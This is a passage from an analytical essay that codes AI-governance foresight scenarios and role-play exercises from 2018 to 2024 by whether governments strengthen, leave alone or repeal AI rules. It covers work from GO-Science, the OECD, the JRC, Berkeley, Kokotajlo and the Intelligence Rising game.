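GO-Science promised to leave policy out of the scenarios, which is the obvious defence of them, but it worded that promise in at least four ways on different pages. The versions differ in whose actions they exclude and in whether a repeal would count.

| What the authors left out | Does this exclude a US repeal? | Does this exclude a UK repeal? |
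|---|---|---|
| "any potential policies from the UK government" | No | Yes |
| "any new policy or approach by the UK government" | No | Yes |
| "new government interventions" | Perhaps, if every government counts | Probably |
| "any new regulations" | No, because a repeal is not a new regulation | No, for the same reason |

The last phrase explains what "without UK government intervention" means, so the authors surely meant it to be about Britain. Read literally, it would even have let them include the repeal of a British rule, but that is probably a drafting accident. The wordings that mention a "policy" or an "approach" are closer to the purpose of the exercise, and both exclude a British repeal.

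Only "new government interventions" could cover other countries, and GO-Science used the same phrase in October, again without naming a country. But the stories suggest that GO-Science never applied it abroad. In them, Western countries make progress in bringing chip production home. Authoritarian states launch AI products and gather data from surveillance of their own citizens. Governments across the world announce plans to work together on safe AI, and some unnamed countries change their regulations. If a policy-off scenario could include all of these actions by foreign governments, it could also have included the American government revoking an executive order.

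There was also good reason to include such a reversal, because Britain doesn't control American AI law. The five scenarios offer little help to an official who wants to know whether a British licensing scheme would survive if the US repealed its AI rules.

GO-Science didn't keep strictly to its own rule either. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company launches a system that many people take for artificial general intelligence, after it passes "the agreed checks and guardrails". GO-Science's advice on surprises describes these as agreed "by government and leading labs", so the government has apparently agreed to a set of safety checks during the story, or at least before the launch. This is a small slip, and the plot needs it, because the story is about a system that passes every test and may still be dangerous. But the one intervention that seems to break the rule adds safeguards.

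The scenarios' shortness is a better excuse for what they leave out. GO-Science reasonably explains that it concentrated on the most notable differences between them, and that something prominent in one may also happen to a lesser extent in the others. It also makes the fair point that it worked quickly and may have missed some perspectives.

### A class for each scenario

The British row is closed, so the coder needs a starting list of rules only for other governments. For the US, the obvious entry is Biden's executive order. GO-Science made its own list of five governance measures, including the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the EU's proposed law and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public. The list doesn't include the executive order, which Biden signed five days after the October paper came out, so GO-Science could hardly have written about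 the order's repeal. The five stories don't show whether the order is still in force in 2030.

| Scenario | Cooperation in 2030 | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | Silent | Companies follow emerging standards and open-source tools are hard to regulate, but no law changes |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | Silent (possible rollback abroad) | Rules change in unnamed countries, in a direction the authors leave open |
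| AI 'Wild West' | 2 | Silent | The authorities cannot keep up with misuse, but the authors don't say how many rules exist |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | Silent (possible rise) | Government and labs have agreed on checks, but nothing shows that a law requires them |
| AI Disappoints | 3 | Silent | Governments grow more willing to cooperate and the public wants regulation, but nobody passes any |

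None of the scenarios qualifies as level, because the authors never state that existing AI rules remain in place.

AI 'Wild West' doesn't include enough detail to be coded "weak from the start", though its name may suggest that code. The harms in the scenario are mostly fraud, espionage and identity theft, which are already illegal. Police forces have too many cases, and the offenders are often in other countries. A world like that could have strict AI laws that nobody manages to enforce, or hardly any AI laws. Authoritarian states in the scenario have "stricter controls", but this is a comparison between countries in 2030 and doesn't show whether any of them has changed its controls.

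Two of the classes are open to argument. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a coder could count the agreed checks as a new duty and class the scenario as rising. But only binding rules count toward the main score, and the checks could be voluntary, like the safety commitments that American companies made to their government in 2023. Since nothing indicates that the checks are compulsory, they belong in the separate column for commitments, as a new commitment. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a coder could infer a rollback from the construction industry's complaints, but half a sentence is too little evidence for guessing the country, the rule and the direction of change.

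How a coder handles silence and these two doubtful cases changes the result completely:

| Coding | Silence counted as level | Silence left out |
|---|---|---|
| All five silent | 5 of 5 fit the claim (100%) | No scenarios left to count |
| One rising, one rollback, three silent | 4 of 5 fit (80%) | 1 of 2 fits (50%) |

The 100 per cent figure is the least trustworthy of the three, because it rests entirely on what the scenarios don't mention. This set is therefore poor evidence that scenario authors expected AI rules to tighten or hold, but better evidence on whether they wrote about rollback. The authors could have had any government except their own undo an AI rule, and they had the American record on the Paris Agreement as a precedent, but the five storylines contain only one ambiguous remark about regulations changing abroad.

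## What other scenario sets from 2018 to 2024 said about rules

The British team deliberately kept its own government's policy unchanged. Other authors from the period let governments act, so they could have written that a parliament had repealed an AI law. Exercises that did so need separate treatment. The sets below include no such repeal. In some scenarios rules multiply, in others technology overtakes them, and in one, companies press for looser rules and the outcome is left open.

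*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, would be an obvious candidate, but it was written after the closing date of 31 December 2024. It reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government on 26 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Its scenarios vary the pace of AI progress, how well people can control AI systems, and the number of leading developers, but not regulation. However, it lists "removing regulatory impediments" to AI adoption among the possible responses, in particular for a future in which AI progress stalls. Nobody can tell whether the same group would have suggested this a year earlier.

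### Four quadrants and no path between them

The OECD took the first international step on AI with its 2019 recommendation. On 15 and 16 October 2024, about three weeks before the US presidential election, it presented four scenarios to its Global Strategy Group. Non-member countries, business representatives and trade unions joined the discussion of global AI governance, and the members then met alone to consider what it meant for the OECD (OECD, 2024).

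The OECD's four scenarios come from a grid. One axis is the priority global governance gives to safety and responsibility, and the other is the priority it gives to inclusion and access. The OECD ranks the scenarios from an ideal one that achieves both goals, through two "suboptimal" ones that achieve one "at the expense of the other", to a worst case that achieves neither. The outline has no end date or sequence of events, so all four scenarios are end states.

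The four quadrants of the OECD's grid cover worlds where governments achieve safety, inclusion, both or neither. The grid would allow governance to move from any quadrant to any other, which makes 12 possible moves. Four of these go from achieving safety to not achieving it, but the OECD's outline doesn't describe any of the 12.

A fall in the safety digit wouldn't prove that a government had weakened a rule, because a government could lose interest in safety and leave every law in place. A coder would record that as a change of purpose. A government could also weaken a rule without the digit falling. If it repealed a testing law because companies already ran stricter tests, the digit would stay at 1.

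The axes make deliberate deregulation hard to see. Low safety is a failure by definition on this grid, so no quadrant describes a government that loosens its rules on purpose and thinks the country is better off. Such a government would probably say that it wanted innovation or more competition, but neither is an axis. The OECD made innovation and competitive markets themes to discuss in all four scenarios, so the grid doesn't require a choice between them and safety.

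The preparatory work also treated policy mainly as something governments had yet to do. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. The OECD's foresight staff planned to use the results in writing scenarios. By June 2024, the OECD (2024) reports, the group had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. It had also compared its priorities with current efforts to see where governments had begun to act and "where potential gaps may remain". Such a comparison separates existing measures from missing ones, but has no obvious place for a measure that exists today and will be gone in two years.

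The members' discussion that June was similar. Some pointed out that AI rules mostly cover developers and leave out the companies that supply computing power. Others wanted more work on risk thresholds, such as reporting duties for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The summary includes an outside objection that these thresholds are arbitrary. That objection is technical, and a government might withdraw such a duty for reasons unrelated to where the threshold is set.

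The group had been working with desirable and undesirable futures when one member proposed "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically but other things stay as they are. A repeal after an ordinary election would fit easily into a future like that, but is much harder to place in a set that runs from an ideal to a worst case. Michael Schönstein, one of the group's chairs, later told members that their scenarios had been "a key input" to the October meeting (OECD, 2025), but the October grid kept the ranking from best to worst.

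A coder should mark all four OECD scenarios "end state only" because the phrase "prioritised at the expense of the other" describes a balance between two goals but not how governments arrived at it.

### Rules that multiply

A European set is much easier to code. Vesnic-Alujevic, Stoermer and colleagues (2019) wrote the four scenarios in *The Future of Government 2030+* for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Each has a short, dated history headed "How did it come about?". The set isn't policy-off either, because the EU and its member states nationalise companies, reform welfare and pass laws in it, so the scenarios could also have included repeals.

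The JRC team built its scenarios from workshop stories rather than from axes. Between November 2017 and March 2018, more than 150 people attended half-day workshops in six EU countries, where they worked in 20 groups and invented stories about life in 2030. The researchers sorted the assumptions behind these stories under seven headings, including "policy/legislation/role of the state", and grouped similar stories. The British team had no such entry on its list, which may be why its storylines contain so little law. Three of the JRC's four scenarios describe what happened to the rules on technology.

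The JRC team also claimed broad coverage, writing that its set "covers the spectrum of plausible futures in a digitalized world", though it admitted that the set leaves out some possible futures. It assumed that democracy would survive in some form, that nothing extremely disruptive would happen, and that digital technology would prevail. Given the team's claim, leaving out a repeal would be more significant here than in a set of four loosely chosen stories.

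The scenario Super Collaborative Government is the hopeful one. AI helps officials predict what people need, citizens own their data, and turnout in national elections is above 80 per cent. In 2030, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is still in force and has been "continuously improved and enforced". Further laws on AI and blockchain have strengthened individual rights. In the scenario, the UN General Assembly voted in 2022 to introduce the GDPR worldwide. The scenario belongs in the rising class for the EU, and presumably for many other governments too.

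In the same scenario, Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues describe regulation as "clear and simple, but irrevocable". Taken literally, "irrevocable" rules out a rollback. They may have meant only that the rules are firm and nobody can escape them, since lawmakers who keep improving a law can also change it. On either reading, rules last in the good future they imagined.

Over-Regulatocracy is a satire on the opposite danger, government that protects people too much. It begins with data scandals, including the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and with disinformation in election campaigns. In 2024 the European Parliament draws up a plan to nationalise the big digital platforms, and the media follow. The scenario calls this an "upward spiral of regulation". By 2030, software drafts the laws, and parliament passes 573 of them in one year. Citizens need two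 incompatible digital tools to register to vote.

Rules also increase in this scenario, which comes closer than any other in the sets to showing no loosening at all. The software produces amendments as well as new laws, and some amendments might loosen something, but the scenario includes no example. The one reform that would have reduced the burden is the "once only" principle, under which people would give the authorities each piece of information a single time. It fails because the government's computer systems don't connect.

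One of the two scenarios describes its world with admiration and the other with mockery, but EU rules on technology grow in both. A reader who planned for only these two would have prepared for good rules or excessive ones, but not for rules that disappear.

### Rules that stop working

The JRC's Private Algocracy is the hardest scenario to classify. American and Chinese digital companies dominate Europe's economy, and their managers have replaced politicians. The EU had adopted the GDPR and then further rules on technologies such as AI, but these "did not bring the expected results". In 2027 Europe introduces a version of China's social credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. Three years later everyone has a microchip with an electronic identity.

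The GDPR as it stood in 2018 would hardly have permitted all this. The EU may have repealed or amended the law, or added a security exemption large enough to cover the microchips. It may also have left the text alone while officials and companies ignored it. Either change to the law would be a rollback, but ignoring it would count as one only if the government had decided to stop enforcing it. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues don't say which happened. They write that the right to privacy "does not exist anymore" and that nobody knows who is in charge of regulating algorithms.

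Their later discussion adds to the doubt, because they warn of what could happen "without standards, regulations and ethical use of technology" set by a democratic government. If the EU passed AI rules in the 2020s and has none by 2030, someone must have removed them. But the warning is general, and it may refer to a lack of effective rules, not of all rules.

Private Algocracy counts as "rising with a possible later rollback" on its wording alone, because it includes new AI rules and no repeal. This label seems odd for a world where microchips are compulsory, but the coding procedure counts a law even if nobody obeys it. A second coder could reasonably choose "rollback", so the final count should show both results.

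Berkeley's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* contains a similar failure, though it involves quantum computing rather than AI. According to CNA, a US research organisation, the University of California's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) developed four scenarios in 2017 from trends that included AI, ubiquitous sensors and "divergent internet regulations". The project continued into 2018, so it falls within the date range only if it is dated by when it ended. Like the British cooperation axis, "divergent" does not specify whether any country's rules become stronger or weaker.

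In the scenario Quantum Leap, a few large governments try to stop quantum computers from spreading. Workshop slides from NSI (2019), a US analysis company, include this attempt. A World Economic Forum (2025) article looking back at the set adds that the governments try to create a global non-proliferation regime, but the technology reaches other countries and criminal networks. The major powers then "consider accelerating quantum dissemination to allies instead of containment".

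This passage comes closer than any other in these sets to showing a government give up a restriction by choice, but it doesn't describe a rollback. The global regime never comes into being, so there is nothing to repeal, and the powers only consider the new policy. The detail about allies also comes from the 2025 article, which was written with knowledge of how the real competition over technology had developed. Quantum Leap doesn't mention AI rules. Neither does The New Wiggle Room, a scenario in the same set in which sensors reveal so much about everyone that people adopt several identities to hide.

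A forecast by one person shows rules falling short in more detail. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described AI's progress year by year, writing 2022 first, then 2023 as if 2022 had gone as written, and so on. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published it on 6 August 2021. It presents a single future, so it belongs on the separate list and not in the count. But the method is good for finding rollbacks, because an author who continues from last year's rules has to decide whether they stay in force.

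In Kokotajlo's entry for 2024, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2026 several countries have rules against AI-generated propaganda, but "the regulations are patchwork" and "often poorly enforced". One rule might apply to Facebook but not the *New York Times*, and another to advertisers but not political campaigns. The scenario counts as rising because countries that had no such rules in the early entries have some by the end. The rules are weak because they are narrowly drafted and poorly enforced, and no legislature repeals or loosens any of them.

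*After the new normal*, a set of five scenarios for EU research policy after Covid, raises the same worry in general terms. In all five, much depends on whether the EU can control technology through regulation, standards and enforcement. The paper predicts that private firms will have ever more influence over new technology and remain "largely outside public control". This concern is about power and doesn't show whether rules become stronger or weaker in any of the scenarios, so the count excludes them.

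People could be equally unprotected in 2030 whether technology has overtaken a law or a government has repealed it, but planners need to prepare differently for the two cases. A government can remedy an outdated law by writing a better one or hiring more inspectors. Those remedies don't help much if the government no longer wants the law, and an official who had practised only with scenarios about clever companies and slow regulators would have had no reason to think about that case.

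### Pressure for looser rules

Several authors wrote scenarios in which some people want weaker rules. In the JRC's fourth scenario, DIY Democracy, governments have run short of money and citizens organise their own schools, transport and health care. The super-rich own highly automated multinationals and use their wealth to try to "change the regulation in their favour". They also pay for some basic public services, such as waste management, to gain political leverage.

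This is a sensible account of how a rollback might begin, but Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues don't name any rule that changes or say what happens to AI rules. The government "tries to resist pressures and retain a neutral role", but there are occasional corruption scandals, so the lobbyists may sometimes get what they want. The state does withdraw support on a large scale, including from pensioners and pupils, but it does so because its tax revenue has fallen, not because anyone has decided to deregulate.

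The pressure in Over-Regulatocracy is even stronger. Industry complains about heavy regulation, and European companies become less competitive. Citizens resent the bureaucracy, and turnout in some countries is below 15 per cent. A real government in this position would probably face a party that promised to scrap half the rules. The scenario rules this out by automating the regulatory process, so companies can't lobby effectively, and by giving most citizens a basic income and a tolerable life, so they don't rebel. It also ends before a small group of critics, who run courses in critical thinking, can grow into the powerful movement they may one day become.

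In Kokotajlo's story, online propaganda has divided Americans so badly by 2026 that the US government and many other Western governments are in gridlock. Gridlock makes new laws less likely to pass, including laws that would weaken existing ones. It gives executive orders less protection. Kokotajlo also assumed that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election and succeed Joe Biden. That keeps the White House with the same party and removes one of the most likely occasions for reversing rules.

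His assumption that rules only get stricter is clearer for rules that companies set for themselves. In his scenario's 2024, neural networks scan posts for hate speech and other forbidden content, "More things keep getting added to the list", and nothing is removed. These are private rules, but the claim attributes the same assumption to scenario authors generally.

In an interview about the forecast, Kokotajlo said that he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to influence public debate, and he expected the trend to continue with better tools. Then, he suggested, "it became uncool for tech companies to do that", and some of them sided with Trump. He wasn't certain of this explanation, and thought the propaganda might exist without anyone having noticed.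 Still, by his own account, he extended a trend in rules that later reversed for political reasons.

He did better on rules imposed by governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about his later work, notes that he predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in late 2022.

### Plots that keep coming back

Some of these stories are older than they look. Misuraca (2019), one of the reviewers of the JRC report, showed its four scenarios in a slide presentation next to a set called *Envisioning Digital Europe 2030*, which he dated to ten years before. The earlier set had proper axes, openness and transparency on one and the integration of "policy intelligence" on the other. Its scenarios pair off neatly with the later ones:

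| Plot | Set from about 2009 | JRC set of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The state controls too much | Leviathan Governance | Over-Regulatocracy |
| Companies take over from the state | Privatised Governance | Private Algocracy |
| Citizens help themselves | Self-Service Governance | DIY Democracy |
| Government and citizens work together | Open Governance | Super Collaborative Government |

The workshop participants may have arrived at these plots on their own, but the researchers chose how to group their stories and may have fitted them to plots they already knew. The EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026), published after the cut-off, still uses these plots. It includes a technocratic government that goes too far and a "big tech power grab" in which companies become states. In the power grab, the EU has been "reformed" to serve the technology giants, an explicit change of purpose. In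 the 2019 version, the companies' managers simply took over.

In another common plot, a scandal is followed by strict rules. Over-Regulatocracy is the clearest example, while the British scenario AI Disappoints includes only the scandal. Such a story could easily continue until people forgot the scandal and tired of the rules, but the JRC scenario fills the six years between the nationalisation plan of 2024 and 2030 with more legislation.

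In the most common plot, rules never catch up with technology. Private Algocracy, Quantum Leap and Kokotajlo's 2026 all use it, and so did the British experts. It is reasonable, because technology often does move faster than law. But it also lets an author arrive at a world with no effective rules without explaining which politician would remove them, or why.

### The classes side by side

| Scenario | Date and horizon | Axes or method | What happens to AI rules | Class |
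|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, all four | October 2024; no end date in the outline | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Priorities differ, with no path between them | Silent (end state only) |
| JRC, DIY Democracy | 2019, for 2030 and beyond | Citizens' stories, grouped by similarity | Companies lobby for changes and the outcome is open | Silent |
| JRC, Private Algocracy | Same | Same | New rules fail to work | Rising (possible later rollback) |
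| JRC, Super Collaborative Government | Same | Same | The GDPR spreads and AI laws follow | Rising |
| JRC, Over-Regulatocracy | Same | Same | Rules multiply and the state takes over platforms | Rising |
| Berkeley, Quantum Leap | 2017 to 2018, for 2025 | Trends in technology and regulation | Controls on quantum computing fail; no AI rule changes | Silent |
| Berkeley, The New Wiggle Room | Same | Same | No AI rule changes | Silent |
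| *Outside the count:* Kokotajlo | August 2021, for 2026 | One future, written year by year | Export controls, then patchy rules on propaganda | Rising |

The three sets add ten scenarios to the count, including the OECD's four, which share a single row. Seven are classed as silent, three as rising and none as level. Adding the five British scenarios brings the silent total to 12 out of 15.

| Coding of Private Algocracy | Silence counted as level | Silence left out |
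|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10 of 10 fit the claim | 3 of 3 fit |
| Rollback | 9 of 10 fit | 2 of 3 fit |

These scores are higher than the evidence supports. The table excludes exercises in which rules are plainly undone, so it can't show how rare clear rollbacks were. It shows what some authors wrote when they didn't include one.

Three scenarios would be too few to generalize from in any case. Even if half of all the scenarios that give a direction for AI rules contained a rollback, there would be a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) that three drawn at random would all lack one. These three are also hardly independent, since the same researchers built them from the same workshops, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

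The selection also leans towards Europe, official bodies and reports about government in general. It contains only two of Berkeley's four scenarios for 2025. It leaves out some of the best-known American work of the period, including the US intelligence community's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), Amy Webb's *The Big Nine* (2019) and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), as well as the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding entries (2022). The works in the table are classed as silent or rising, but the omitted ones may not be.

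The selection can support the narrower claim that official teams in Paris, Brussels and London seldom treated the survival of existing rules as an open question in their scenarios about AI and government. The JRC team wrote about the law at length and mostly described it as expanding or failing. The OECD did not say in which direction the law would change.

Berkeley's next set of scenarios would be a good addition to the count. CLTC designed four scenarios set around 2030 and discussed them in workshops during 2023, from Washington to Kigali and Singapore. It wanted to explore the "trade-offs in goals and values" that decision-makers would face. A government that has to trade safety against another goal has a motive to loosen a rule. Clifford Lynch pointed out in a notice about the report that CLTC released the scenarios as a separate document, so a coder can examine the storylines separately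 from the workshops' interpretations.

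## Which exercises allowed rules to be undone

None of the 15 written scenarios coded so far contains a clear repeal of an AI rule. Role-play exercises are a better place to look, because players act as governments and companies over several turns and can abandon what they agreed earlier. The best-documented AI example from before 2025 is Intelligence Rising, a game designed mainly by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. Its players broke international agreements on AI, and some agreements failed after the US presidency changed party. But its designers don't report any case of a government repealing a domestic AI rule.

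### Permitted, occurred, reported

An exercise *permitted* a rollback if a player or author was free to choose one. A rollback *occurred* if someone chose one, and it was *reported* if a published account mentions it. A reported rollback must have occurred, and one that occurred must have been permitted, but a rollback could be permitted without occurring, or occur without being reported.

The only events in a written scenario are the ones on the page, but much of what happens in a game may go unreported. Players may talk for hours and take dozens of actions, and the organisers may publish a paragraph about it or nothing.

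The absence of a reported repeal is weak evidence that players never repealed a rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that players repealed a domestic AI rule in one game out of ten, and that each repeal had a one in five chance of reaching the published account. Any given game would then have a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 probability of producing a reported repeal. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising looked back on 43 games. Over that many games, the chance of no reported repeal would be 0.98⁴³, or about 42 per cent, even though players would have repealed a rule in around four of them.

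### How the game works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the first two years of the project, which included more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the early, unstructured version, players chose their own roles, such as president, general, technology executive, campaigner or UN official. They were to pursue that person's goals while respecting real-world constraints.

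A game has four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, so it covers 4 to 16 years. In each turn, players negotiate, then take private actions, and then public ones. The facilitator decides the results, sometimes with a random number generator, and opens the next turn with an update on the state of the world. After the last turn, the facilitator reveals anything still hidden, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with.

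As a rule of thumb, the designers also wanted one action in ten to be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. In many games, the repeal of a popular safety law could have been one of these actions.

A later, semi-structured version has eight roles: the US president and secretary of defence, the Chinese president and defence minister, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Alphabet and Tencent. Research follows a fixed "technology tree", in which players must develop earlier technologies to unlock later ones. Each organisation has limited units of AI "talent" and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project. A "world chaos" score tracks global instability.

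The game kept changing after that. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the project began, lists five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players, assigns each team the role of the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet, and says that players were invited because of their experience in developing or regulating AI.

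### Whether a player could withdraw a rule

In the unstructured game, players could undo rules, because only time and imagination limited their actions. A player acting as the US president could have announced the end of a licensing scheme, and the facilitator would have worked out the consequences. The semi-structured game restricted research much more than politics. Avin and colleagues noted in 2020 that some players happily went beyond even the research system, for instance by founding new organisations.

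Governments could leave agreements too, since players negotiated them with each other and could stop complying in a later turn. They could also break an agreement with a private action and hope nobody noticed.

Repeal is nevertheless missing from the paper's list of actions that players had tried. That list includes regulating AI technologies, products, data or talent, taxing technology companies and breaking them up. A separate list of topics that came up in play includes international agreements on AI. Both lists are summaries, and the authors say the list of topics is incomplete, so a player may have withdrawn a rule without the paper mentioning it.

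The 2020 paper prints only one final result, from a game in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. When the game ends in 2035, unemployment is 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income keeps most people content, and China is preparing to build a small city on Mars. The published extract describes only this end state, so a coder can't tell whether any of the presidents adopted an AI law during the game or later repealed one.

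The design also made domestic repeals unlikely. The eight-player version has no legislature, court or regulator, so a rule exists only if a player creates it or the facilitator mentions it. Starting dates ranged from 2020 to 2028, and a game set in 2020 began with almost no AI-specific law to repeal. In at least one online version, each team could take only two actions per turn besides research. A president who used one to scrap a minor rule would have had only one left for diplomacy or defence.

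### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024), writing with Gruetzemacher, reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They released the paper that October, so both the games and the paper came before the US presidential election in November. The journal version is Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*.

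Three facilitators supplied the observations. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games, so for the other 26 (60 per cent) the paper relies on their memory.

By this time the game had US elections, which a dice roll decided every two turns. This is an important difference from the British scenarios, which left elections out. Assuming each party had an even chance every time, three elections would bring at least one change of party in seven games out of eight (1 − ½ × ½ × ½). Other reasonable odds would also have made players deal with a new president fairly often.

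The facilitators reported two kinds of event that count as rollbacks of international commitments. In one, a party to an AI treaty defected by leaving it or breaking its terms. In the other, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which damaged trust between countries and broke agreements the previous administration had made. An ordinary election was enough to cause this, without an accident, scandal or new technology. Joe Biden was president during most of the period, so in most games the first change of party could probably only have been from Democrat to Republican. The finding therefore doesn't show that the players thought Democrats would never break an agreement.

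In a third observation, closer to a change of purpose, players took some action on safety early on, and then their attention drifted to other goals. This can make defection easier, because a player who no longer cares about an agreement has less reason to keep it.

Companies behaved similarly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on the game, quotes the paper's finding that technology firms usually end up in a race, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". A coder would record this as a company's rollback only if the firm had made a specific promise and then dropped it. A firm that never meant what it told the government has misled it without weakening a rule.

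The paper doesn't report that any player repealed a particular domestic AI rule. It also excludes games that used a "policy tree". Judging by the name, the policy tree structured policy choices the way the technology tree structures research, so players may have been most likely to adopt a domestic law and later withdraw it in those games.

### One agreement from signing to collapse

One online game, run by Gruetzemacher, is known in enough detail to follow an agreement from start to finish. The players later wrote down what they remembered.

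The US team wanted to stop the development of advanced AI capabilities. After six years of game time, the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent had agreed to halt most of that research and concentrate on safety. The US government would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all four would share the results of their safety research. But the agreement had no arbiter. The facilitator also controlled other AI companies, which had not signed it and continued their research.

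Meanwhile China had been building up its cyber power. In this version, a team won outright if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else in one kind of power for a full round, and China was getting close. The US team therefore let Alphabet know that it would overlook research on autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement banned. Alphabet's player went further and openly pursued human-level decision-making, a step towards artificial general intelligence. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States later responded with nuclear weapons. By then voters had elected a Republican president, largely because of the breach, so the election was a result of the agreement's collapse.

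In Gruetzemacher's summary, Alphabet broke the agreement unilaterally. But the players who acted for the United States and Alphabet both remembered that the US government had first agreed not to enforce the ban. A coder would then classify the case as a rollback, because the government suspended its own commitment, rather than as a company breaking a rule that its government still supported. The players reached this decision in a private conversation, which a facilitator may miss or leave out. If facilitators' memories of the other games have similar gaps, the 2024 paper probably misses some rollbacks by governments.

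This case also shows how the rules of a game can cause a reversal. The US team gave up on the agreement because another team was about to win and the rules did not allow a shared victory. Real governments also fear falling behind, but their competition does not end with a declared winner when one country gets three points ahead. The player representing China had played before and expected opponents who cared about AI safety to be cooperative, so he planned from the start to take advantage of them. A group with different attitudes might have kept the agreement, or never signed it.

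### Other exercises from before 2025

Kokotajlo's written forecast for 2026 contains no repeal, but he also designed a tabletop game about AI advancing very rapidly that year. Two groups played it at The Curve, a conference, in November 2024. *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, a newsletter issue by one of the players, describes one group's game.

The author played OpenAI, and another player acted as Donald Trump, who had just won the real election. The OpenAI side tried to warn the president about the safety of the AI systems, but he was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The US government combined the country's AI efforts into one project, and a die roll decided who would run it. Near the end, the players agreed to pause AI development, but the pause was too weak to have worked. The outcome was good only because an earlier die roll had made the AI systems well-intentioned.

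The newsletter doesn't mention anyone repealing an AI rule, even though the players knew that a president from the other party would take office in two months. Repeal may still have been allowed, and someone may have tried it. In a story where AI overtakes human abilities within a year or so, the players may have thought a reporting duty from 2023 was too minor to repeal.

Some exercises left little room for a repeal because they were about emergencies. On 13 June 2024, a US government cybersecurity group brought officials and companies together to practise responding to an attack on an AI-enabled system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAIWIRE, an exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident and then a series of random complications, and write a response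 to each. In both exercises the participants' job is to deal with an incident, so repealing an AI law would fall outside the task. RAND's later "Day After AGI" exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), are similar. A simulated national security adviser leads a meeting about one acute crisis, and participants recommend a course of action to the president.

A short search found no scenario sets written before 2025 in which a new government repeals AI rules or closes a safety body. The search consisted of one query on a preprint server and three on the web, which paired AI tabletop exercises or governance scenarios with terms such as "repeal", "rollback", "deregulation" and "new administration". It covered only summaries of the results, not full texts, and no query dealt with the collapse of treaties. The search could easily have missed a set with a repeal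 halfway through one of its stories, so such sets may still exist.

The most explicit expectation of a domestic rollback from this period came in a forecast. Two days after the 2024 election, Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Trump would "radically scale back" the executive branch's work on best practices for the AI industry, and that the government would concentrate instead on American competitiveness, especially against China. The trigger was again a change of president, and the forecast includes both a weakening of existing policy and a change of purpose. But it describes only one future, and the election result was already known when it was written.

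| Exercise | Could players undo a rule? | Did they? | What the published accounts mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, games up to 2020 | Yes | Unknown | Regulation and international agreements, but no repeal |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games from 2020 to 2024 | Yes | Agreements, yes; domestic rules, unknown | Defections from treaties, and agreements that broke after a change of party |
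| Kokotajlo's game at The Curve, 2024 | Probably | Unknown | A weak pause, but no repeal |
| US cyberattack exercise, 2024 | Outside the task | Unlikely | The response to an attack |
| HAIWIRE | Outside the task | Unlikely | Responses to random incidents |

### Whether games produce more reversals than written scenarios

There is good reason to expect exercises with players to allow rules to be undone, because players don't know the ending. They react to the latest turn, and an agreement that suited them in one turn may be a burden in the next. Kokotajlo observed in 2021 that authors write most stories backwards, starting with an idea of the ending and arranging events to reach it. If the planned ending is a world with strict AI rules, an author who includes a repeal in the fourth year then has to reverse it.

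Players also have opponents who can break agreements. A player acting for China has no duty to make the American player's treaty succeed, whereas an author who writes every government's part can let them all keep their promises. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. People who acted out the roles with each other did much better. The experiments covered particular disputes, so they don't show that a role-play can predict AI law ten years ahead, but they do suggest that a lone author will find it hard to foresee when a government would abandon a deal.

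Written scenarios also usually have to get past people who can reject an event because it seems implausible. The British team removed combinations that its experts thought made no sense. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's finding that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, though they would accept the same events as history. They include Trump's election in 2016 among the outcomes that people had thought unthinkable. In a game, a facilitator can also reject an odd move, but once a dice roll has decided that there is a new president, the players have to continue from there.

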